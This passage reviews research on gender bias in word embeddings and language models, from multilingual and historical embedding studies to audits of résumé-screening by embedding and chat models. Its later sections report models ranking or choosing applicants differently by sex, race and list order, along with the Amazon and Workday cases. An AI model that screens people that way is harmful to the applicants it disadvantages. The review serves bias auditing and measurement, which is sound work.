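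Word frequency is a more serious problem. A rare name can end up near negative words simply because both are rare, as van Loon and colleagues showed for names common among Black Americans.

They also compared the apparent prejudice in each metropolitan area's tweets with four measures besides implicit racial bias, and three of the correlations had the wrong sign. Areas whose tweets seemed more prejudiced had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less residential segregation. This makes sense if the embedding test was mostly detecting places where few Black people live, since names common among Black Americans are rare in tweets from those places. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region hardly changed the correlation with implicit racial bias, so the usual controls would not have exposed the problem.

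The same could happen with gender. If newswire mentions men by name more often than women, which seems likely, female names will end up closer to negative words. That could hide a real tendency to write more warmly about women, and it could also explain why male names come out slightly more positive in the Wikipedia and newswire model. Sutton and colleagues did not control for frequency. A fair test would compare male and female names that are equally common in the text.

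### Forty-five languages

The widest test of other languages is by DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020), in *How Language Shapes Prejudice Against Women*. They used fastText embeddings of Wikipedia and Common Crawl text, and first checked that each embedding separated pleasant nouns such as *beauty* from unpleasant ones such as *emergency*. Latin, Vietnamese and Cebuano failed this check in both sources. After a few other exclusions, 44 languages remained in the Wikipedia data and 45 in the Common Crawl data.

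For gender, they translated a list of 216 words adapted from Bolukbasi and colleagues, which ranges from *he* and *she* to *grandson*, *widow* and *businesswoman*. For sentiment, they adapted the WEAT list of 25 positive words, such as *love*, *honest* and *diploma*, and 25 negative ones, such as *murder*, *poverty* and *divorce*. Their measure of prejudice amounts to

$$\text{prejudice}=(M_{+}-M_{-})-(F_{+}-F_{-})$$

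where $M_{+}$ is the average cosine between male words and positive words, $M_{-}$ the average between male words and negative words, and $F_{+}$ and $F_{-}$ are the same for female words. A number above zero means that male words are more positive than female words. "Prejudice against women" in this study therefore does mean that women come out as less positive than men. It does not mean that female words lie closer to negative words than to positive ones, and in English they do not.

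| English text | Gender words | Cosine with positive words | Cosine with negative words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Female | 0.2220 | 0.2137 | 0.0083 |
| Wikipedia | Male | 0.2100 | 0.1936 | 0.0164 |
| Common Crawl | Female | 0.1518 | 0.1454 | 0.0064 |
| Common Crawl | Male | 0.1461 | 0.1383 | 0.0078 |

In English Wikipedia, male words are more positive than female words by 0.0081, which is significant at the 0.05 level. In English Common Crawl text, the gap is 0.0014 and is not significant. Positive words lie closer to female words than to male words in both texts, as Rozado would expect, but negative words also lie closer to female words, by a wider margin.

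English has few gendered nouns, so DeFranza and colleagues count it among the genderless languages, along with Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. The gendered languages, such as French and Russian, assign a grammatical gender to most nouns.

| Languages | Wikipedia: average prejudice | Wikipedia: significant | Common Crawl: average prejudice | Common Crawl: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 0.010 | 17 of 28 | 0.016 | 19 of 28 |
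| Genderless | 0.002 | 4 of 16 | 0.002 | 0 of 17 |

Every significant result favours men except the one for Korean Wikipedia, which favours women. Whether a language has grammatical gender accounts for 21% of the variation between languages in Wikipedia and 30% in Common Crawl. The link remained after the researchers controlled for national differences in gender equality, corruption, religious diversity, human development and climate. In *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*, Young (2020) reports the researchers' explanation that people who constantly use masculine and feminine nouns may keep reinforcing their attitudes to men and women.

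Grammar could also produce the result without such attitudes. Five of the 25 positive words are clearly adjectives (*loyal*, *gentle*, *honest*, *lucky* and *happy*), compared with two of the negative ones (*ugly* and *rotten*). Dictionaries of French or Russian list adjectives in their masculine form, which writers mostly use with masculine nouns. If the translated lists contained these forms, the positive list would lie closer to male words because it has more adjectives.

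The results for individual languages partly fit this explanation. In Common Crawl, all nine Slavic languages and five of the seven Romance languages significantly favour men, and adjectives in both groups usually have separate masculine and feminine forms. Among German, Dutch, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose adjectives have no distinct masculine form in the dictionary, only Dutch shows a significant gap. Lithuanian does not fit, since it has masculine adjective forms but no significant gap.

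Masculine word forms may also help explain a second finding. Young reports that in gendered languages, words for both competence and warmth were closer to male words than to female words, although people usually see warmth as a female trait. Both lists consist almost entirely of adjectives, such as *capable* and *friendly*, whose masculine forms would bring them closer to male words.

The languages are also not independent of one another. The nine Slavic languages account for almost half of the 19 significant results in Common Crawl. DeFranza and colleagues controlled for language family, but they used broad categories such as Indo-European, which puts Russian and Spanish in the same family as English.

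DeFranza and colleagues found that Polish significantly favours men in both kinds of text. But *Stereotypically thinking*, which collected human ratings of Polish and English nouns, found that nouns people consider stereotypically masculine tend to be more unpleasant. Rozado found the same tendency in English embeddings, using a similar comparison between how gendered a word is and how pleasant it is.

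### Why English gives conflicting answers

Rozado analyzed fastText embeddings of English Common Crawl text, as did DeFranza and colleagues. Rozado found a correlation of 0.25 in favour of women on the axis from men to women, while DeFranza and colleagues found almost no difference. Their types of text and training methods were very similar, so the choice of words probably explains much of the disagreement.

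The sentiment words are one likely cause. Rozado also tried the 50 WEAT words, which gave an average correlation of 0.02 on that axis, so a near-zero result in English is about what one would expect from this list. The gender words differ too. The longer list includes *widow*, *witch* and *menopause* for women and *monastery*, *bull* and *viagra* for men. Some of these words have associations unrelated to attitudes about gender. For example, *widow* will lie near *death* because a widow is a woman whose spouse has died.

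But longer gender lists do not always favour men. Charlesworth and colleagues found in 2021 that seven collections of English text, on the whole, associated women with good words and men with bad ones. They expected this from research on the "women are wonderful" effect, though they acknowledged that it may seem odd because people usually associate higher-status groups with good things. Their main conclusions also held when they used the gender words from DeFranza and colleagues. The type of text may therefore also matter, since theirs was mostly conversation, fiction and scripts rather than encyclopedia articles.

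Children's books may associate women with good and men with bad more strongly than adult fiction does. According to the news report *Young children learn gender stereotypes from storybooks*, researchers found more gender stereotypes in children's books than in adult fiction, and they counted this association as one of them.

In *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019) found that words for women were closer to negative traits than to positive ones, while words for men were closer to positive traits. They trained GloVe on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews and 3.4 million Yelp restaurant reviews.

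Their examples of positive traits include *industrious* and *career oriented*, and their negative examples include *lazy* and *homebound*. A text that links women with the home and men with careers will therefore look hostile to women when measured with this list, even if its writers describe home life fondly. The result is evidence of a stereotype about work and character, but weak evidence about whether women are linked with positive or negative words in general.

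### Two centuries of books

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, used separate word2vec embeddings for each decade of Google Books from 1800 to 1999, a collection of about 850 billion words. They calculated the average cosine similarity between each of about 600 personality traits and a list of words for men, did the same with a list of words for women, and subtracted one average from the other. They then took the ten traits most associated with each sex by this measure and averaged modern ratings of how pleasant those traits are, on a scale from −4 to +4.

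Over the whole period, both lists of traits were positive on average, but the men's was more positive, at 1.75 compared with 1.15 for the women's. The men's list is *able, competent, enterprising, honest, independent, brave, efficient, confident, practical* and *decisive*. The women's list is *charming, feminine, soft, romantic, modest, fair, lonely, gentle, tender* and *helpless*.

The gap depends heavily on two words, *lonely* and *helpless*. If each has a rating of −1.25 or lower, the other eight traits on the women's list average at least 1.75, as high as the men's list. An average of ten extreme traits also measures something different from a correlation over thousands of words, because the traits in between could lean slightly towards women without changing the average.

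The researchers found no significant trend in the pleasantness of the top traits for either sex, although the traits changed. In the 1990s, the men's list included *clever* and *honest* but also *ignorant* and *stupid*, and the women's list included *insightful* and *observant* but also *abusive* and *compulsive*. When the researchers used about 14,000 words of all kinds instead of traits, the top words for men became slightly more positive over time, while those for women showed no significant trend.

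The traits associated with men and women also became more alike. The correlation between how strongly each trait goes with men and how strongly it goes with women rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in the 1990s. By then the remaining difference was fairly small, so it would be risky to base a general claim about recent books on the ten most distinctive traits for each sex.

Modern ratings may misjudge old words, as the researchers acknowledge. A later study led by Charlesworth, *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, instead scored each trait within its own decade, by whether it was closer to words like *excellent* or *horrible*. It covered 1900 to 2015 and added newspaper and web text. The pleasantness of group stereotypes was still stable on average, though it drifted down in Google Books and up in a smaller historical collection.

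The 36 pairs of groups in this later study include old and young, and rich and poor, but not women and men, so the study does not extend that comparison. Charlesworth does give an example about women when illustrating the findings in Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023), saying that people used to call women hysterical and now call them emotional.

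### Where the result holds, vanishes and reverses

Positive words lean female most consistently in recent English web and news text, when studies compare common gendered nouns and pronouns with thousands of words. The lean disappears with most sets of first names, and with the longer list of gendered words in English Common Crawl. Positive words lean male in English Wikipedia with that longer list, in most of the gendered languages, in customer reviews, and for the most distinctive traits in historical books.

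All the reversals come from tests with far fewer sentiment words than Rozado's main lexicon, and some of the word lists favour men for reasons unrelated to general sentiment. They are therefore weak evidence against Rozado's result for popular English embeddings, but they also leave little support for extending that result to names, other languages or earlier periods. A better test would use one large lexicon in several languages, with adjectives in both masculine and feminine forms, and with names and nouns matched for frequency.

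| Study | Text | Words for gender | Sentiment words | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Seven English embeddings | Nouns such as *man* and *woman* | 3,623 words | Women more positive; average correlation 0.19 |
| Rozado | The same | 400 first names | The same | Almost no difference; average correlation 0.04 |
| Caliskan and colleagues (2022) | English web text | 16 words such as *she* and *son* | About 19,700 rated words | Women more positive; correlations 0.07 and 0.14 |
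| Charlesworth and colleagues (2021) | English speech, books and scripts | Female and male words | Good and bad words | Women more positive; effect size 0.53 |
| *The Cinderella Complex* | Film synopses | Leading characters | Happiness of the language | Women more positive |
| Hoyle and colleagues | 3.5 million English books | Gendered nouns | Adjectives describing them | No significant difference |
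| Sutton and colleagues | Wikipedia and newswire | First names | Emotion word lists | Men slightly more positive, or no clear difference |
| DeFranza and colleagues | English Common Crawl | 216 gendered words | 50 words | No significant difference; cosine gap 0.001 |
| DeFranza and colleagues | English Wikipedia | The same | The same | Men more positive; cosine gap 0.008 |
| DeFranza and colleagues | Gendered languages | The same, translated | The same, translated | Men more positive; average gaps 0.010 and 0.016 |
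| Mishra and colleagues | Amazon and Yelp reviews | Female and male words | Positive and negative traits | Men more positive |
| Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji | Google Books, 1800–1999 | Lists of words for men and women | Ten most distinctive traits for each sex | Men more positive; 1.75 against 1.15 on a scale from −4 to +4 |

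## What happens when embeddings and newer models are used

Neither Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 nor Rozado in 2020 tested a program that uses an embedding. Other researchers have since built such programs and compared their mistakes about women and men. The gender leans of words in an embedding did not predict those mistakes well, and the mistakes disadvantaged women in some cases and men in others.

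### Do embedding tests predict a program's mistakes?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made them more or less stereotyped in steps. Sometimes they removed training sentences that fit a stereotype (a woman as a housekeeper) or sentences that contradict one. In other cases, they moved words such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. After each change, they ran WEAT on the embedding, then ran a program that used the embedding. One program worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and another flagged hateful tweets. If WEAT predicted unfairness, a more stereotyped embedding would give a larger gap between the program's errors for women and for men.

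The pronoun program showed this pattern with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate, but not with fastText. This program was the most likely to show a link because its test sentences and the WEAT lists both use common careers. The results for hateful English tweets showed no overall relationship. Recall, the share of hateful tweets that the program catches, had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished embedding and a moderate negative one when they altered the text. None of the gender correlations for Spanish tweets was positive.

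The tweet program also shows how hard it is to say which sex an embedding disadvantages. Before any alteration, its recall, the share of hateful tweets it caught, was six points lower for English tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, whichever embedding it used. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, was four points lower for tweets aimed at men with word2vec but ten points higher with fastText.

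Later studies suggest that the link between bias in a model and bias in its behaviour depends on the data used to measure them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the programs' own test data, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but weak or absent ones for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation also depended on the data in a newer language model. A strong correlation between internal bias and behaviour disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured the two on different datasets.

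*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that status associations in current models do not reliably predict leakage into their decisions. Its review of earlier work also reports that a model's score on an association test can change while its behaviour stays the same.

An embedding test is most informative about programs that make decisions about the same words. The association of *engineer* with men is a good reason to check a program that links engineers with pronouns. But neither that association nor the association of positive words with women shows how any program treated women.

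### Guessing people's jobs from their biographies

A program that recognizes occupations could help recruiters search online for people who do a particular job. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the person's job, and trained programs to guess the job from the rest.

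Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. One program recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it found. If a second program with the same error rates then screened those surgeons, women's share would fall to about 9%. Men were at a similar disadvantage in jobs done mostly by women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing a biography. The simplest records which words occur in it, without an embedding. The second averages the fastText vectors of its words, and the third feeds those vectors into a neural network. In the table, a high correlation means that the programs recognize women more easily than men in jobs done mostly by women, and the reverse in jobs done mostly by men. The last column gives the share of guesses that changed when the researchers removed first names and swapped words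 like *he* and *she*.

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, names and pronouns deleted | Guesses changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network using fastText vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlations are almost as high without an embedding as with one, so the programs can learn the pattern from the biographies alone, and correcting the embedding would not remove it. The swap test gives better evidence that embeddings make a difference. Averaging fastText vectors more than doubled the share of guesses that depended on gendered words, although the neural network, which used the same vectors, was slightly less sensitive to those words than the plain word list.

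Some of the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. The word-list program misclassified some female surgeons as physicians or professors and some female rappers as models, then classified them correctly after the swap. It also misclassified male paralegals as attorneys and male interior designers as architects. A mistake like that does not always hurt the person. A male paralegal would be missing from a search for paralegals but would turn up in a search for attorneys, who usually earn more.

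Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them, with almost no loss of accuracy. Other programs could still correctly predict a person's sex from the remaining text about two times in three. *Husband*, *mother* and *women* were among the most predictive words.

### Why removing the gender axis is not enough

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed to prevent such harm by removing the gender component from words like *nurse* and *programmer*. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remains in the altered Google News embedding and in a version of GloVe trained to keep gender in a single number that users can drop.

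The researchers began with the words that had leaned most strongly male or female before the change. A clustering program sorted 1,000 of these words into two groups without using their original leans. A second program trained on another 1,000 words, labelled as male-leaning or female-leaning, and then classified 4,000 new ones. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. The researchers also checked whether an occupation's original lean still predicted how many of its neighbouring words had leaned male.

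| Test | Google News, original | Google News, altered | GloVe, standard | GloVe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the expected cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| New words classified correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of job lean with male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Much of the bias remains because deleting the gender direction removes only the product of two words' gender leans from their similarity, as in the hiring score earlier. For two typical occupations in the Google News embedding, that product is about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, while even random pairs of words have an average cosine similarity of 0.13. After the deletion, *nurse* is equally far from *he* and *she* but still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

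A hiring program could use those neighbours to favour men even if it is given no names or pronouns, for example by giving higher scores to résumés that resemble those of past male employees.

Some of the gender associations that remain after debiasing are not stereotypes. The most female-leaning words include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-leaning ones include *rookie* and *training camp*. Words about clothing or sport belong together because they share a subject, and an embedding that scattered them would be less useful. Gonen and Goldberg show that the original leanings are easy to recover, but they don't show how much of what remains would affect a decision.

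### Text-embedding models

Most of the programs above used static embeddings of single words. A current text-embedding model instead produces one vector for a whole passage, such as a résumé. It computes a vector for each word based on the word and its context, then derives the passage's vector from these. Developers train the model on pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that matching texts get similar vectors and other texts get less similar ones. A search program can then compare a query with millions of documents by cosine similarity.

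In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compared nine models from companies and research groups, including Amazon, Cohere, Google and OpenAI. They measured whether each of about sixty occupations was closer to *woman* or *man*, and to *girl* or *boy*. Some results resembled those from 2016. *Nurse* and *homemaker* generally leaned female, and *captain*, *boss* and *manager* generally leaned male.

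The models differed in much else. In Google's BERT, most occupations were closer to the male words, while in OpenAI's model most were closer to the female ones. In Meta's Llama 2, every occupation was closer to the female words, and *construction worker* and *supervisor* had some of the strongest female associations. The direction could also depend on which gendered words were used. In Cohere's model, *lawyer*, *accountant* and *cleaner* were closer to *man* than to *woman*, but closer to *girl* than to *boy*.

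Llama 2's result probably has little to do with occupations. If *woman* and *girl* are closer than *man* and *boy* to words in general in that model, every job will lean female. Rakivnenko and colleagues did not include ordinary nouns for comparison, so they cannot rule this out. They also rank the models by the spread of their scores, from about 0.04 in Voyage AI's model to 0.7 in one from the Technical University of Darmstadt. That ranking is unreliable because different models' similarity scores are not on a common scale. These models are also made for passages, so their vectors for single words may be a poor guide to how they rank résumés.

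### Résumés with men's and women's names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested text-embedding models on résumés. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine broad occupations, and added a name with the surname Williams to the top of each résumé. They ranked the résumés by their cosine similarity to each job description, then checked whether men's and women's names were equally common in the top 10%. They ran this test with three models for each of the nine occupations, making 27 tests in total.

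Other researchers gave job applications to chat models, which follow written instructions. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026; preprint 2025) gave 22 chat models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated each test with the names swapped. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked models for a yes or no on one applicant at a time, using 48,048 matched pairs per model.

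eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports a contrasting study by Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi. They used 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked open models, which anyone can download, to choose between equally qualified men and women.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three text-embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Men favoured in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3, no clear difference in 10 |
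| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | Choose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | The same | Rate one CV from 1 to 10 | Women very slightly higher (*d* = 0.09) |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 chat models | Say yes or no to one applicant | One model favours men by 1.92 percentage points; ten favour women by 0.18 to 5.80; two show no gap |
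| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, in eWeek | Mid-sized open models | Choose between two applicants | Men favoured, especially for better-paid jobs |

Most of the chat-model results favour women, though usually by a small amount. In Rozado's test, the models compared each pair of CVs twice, with the genders swapped, and chose the woman 56.9% of the time. A choice based only on the CVs' content would be the same both times, which counts once for the man and once for the woman. Pairs in which the woman won both times therefore outnumbered those in which the man did by about 14 in 100. All 22 models favoured women, as did the totals for all 70 occupations, although the result for carpenters was not significant.

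Other studies report smaller or less uniform gaps. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in health care. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants.

The average for women can hide differences by race. In the GPT-3.5 study by An and colleagues, White women scored 0.22 points higher than White men and Black women 0.38 points higher, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower. If an employer set the cutoff at 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely. Part of the gap between the sexes is therefore a penalty for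 Black men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that leading models more generally also favor women and penalize Black men.

Race makes the embedding study harder to interpret too. Wilson and Caliskan found that men were favoured overall, but not when they compared people of the same race. Among White names, women did better in seven tests and men in five. Among Black names, women did better in 18 and men in four. The 10% cut-off falls in a different place in a mixed pool of names, which might explain the contradiction, but Wilson and Caliskan do not resolve it. "Embedding models favour men" is therefore a weak summary of these results. The pattern is much clearer for Black men, who did worse than White men in all 27 tests.

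The rankings also don't follow the gender leans of occupations. If a program multiplied the lean of the job by the lean of the name, women's names should do worst in engineering and best in human resources, because women hold about 15% of the engineering jobs and 77% of the human resources jobs in Wilson and Caliskan's data. But the only three fields in which any model favoured women's names were engineering, sales and marketing management. No model favoured them in human resources. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat men as the default whatever the occupation.

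### Why the results differ

Studies of the same chat model can produce opposite results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the test by An and colleagues, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they set different tasks, since An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100 and Gao and colleagues asked for a single word. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, from favouring men to favouring women. But GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 already favoured women.

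Training may plausibly explain why chat models differ from embedding models. Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and avoid responses they consider harmful, including discriminatory ones. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this post-training overcorrects. The results from Gao and colleagues offer some support, because the models they tested that favour Black applicants also tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same training affected both. The three embedding models, by contrast, all descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which learned only to predict the next word.

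None of these studies compared a model's hiring decisions before and after post-training, so the explanation is untested, and Rozado leaves the cause open. If post-training is the cause, a chat model that favours women in 2025 is no evidence that a program built on the Google News word2vec embedding would have treated them fairly in 2016, because word2vec never went through post-training.

Comparing two applicants directly also seems to reveal a preference that doesn't appear in separate ratings. The models Rozado tested chose women clearly more often when comparing pairs of CVs, but none showed a significant difference when rating CVs one at a time. A tiny advantage can decide the choice between two nearly equal CVs without changing either one's score on a scale of 1 to 10. Employers who use such software to pick from a shortlist may therefore see more bias than those who use it to score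 every application.

The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. Rozado's models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time. If the two effects add up, a woman would be picked about 43% of the time when listed second and about 70% when listed first. *Fragile preferences* found a stronger order effect in GPT-4o-mini. When choosing between a man and a woman, the model picked the applicant in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, but the woman only 54.8%. Exchanging the names, as Rozado did, stops order from creating a false gender gap, but a company that always lists applicants in the same order doesn't have that protection.

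Names are an imperfect signal of sex because they also suggest race, age and class, and some are much more common than others. In their main test, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones, in line with the US population. When they used equally common names, the racial result reversed, with Black names doing better in 14 of 27 tests and White names in six. Shortening each résumé to a name and a job title produced six additional significant gender differences, all favouring women. The overall preference for men therefore depends partly on how much text surrounds the name.

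Two other tests make it less likely that Rozado's result comes from some other quality of the names. Stating each applicant's sex on the CV raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. When applicants were identified only as "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", with men and women given each label equally often, the difference between the sexes disappeared.

The job and its description can also matter. The models Rozado tested chose the woman more often in occupations with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.48. Chat models can therefore reproduce a stereotype about jobs while favouring women overall. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations repeated the language of leadership and technical skill from advertisements in male-dominated fields. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on such wording and on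 how the task is framed. These factors and the use of smaller open models could partly explain why the Indian advertisements gave a different result.

Some recent tests find no consistent direction of gender bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. Some models lowered their scores for both sexes when a name appeared, others raised them for both, and one raised them only for women applying for a human resources job. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open models played job seekers and rated their interest in an advertisement. Within each racial group, women's and men's ratings differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10. Subtly exclusionary wording in an advertisement lowered ratings by 0.73 points, even without mention of race.

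### From experiments to real applicants

All these experiments used invented applicants or altered documents. This isolates the effect of a name well, but it leaves out the recruiters who may overrule the software and the real differences between men's and women's résumés. Rozado notes that the CVs in his study were deliberately similar in quality, so the results provide little evidence about choices between a strong applicant and a weak one.

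The best-known case of a company's own hiring tool favouring men is Amazon's. According to Rakivnenko and colleagues, Amazon trained the tool mostly on the applications of successful male candidates, and it learned to penalize references to women, such as membership of an all-women's choir. Amazon scrapped the tool. Its bias did not depend on the geometry of a word embedding, since the mostly male training data could have produced it even if every word in the language had been neutral.

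Courts are now considering whether widely used software has done similar harm. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. To decide that, the court will need evidence about how the software treated real job applicants.
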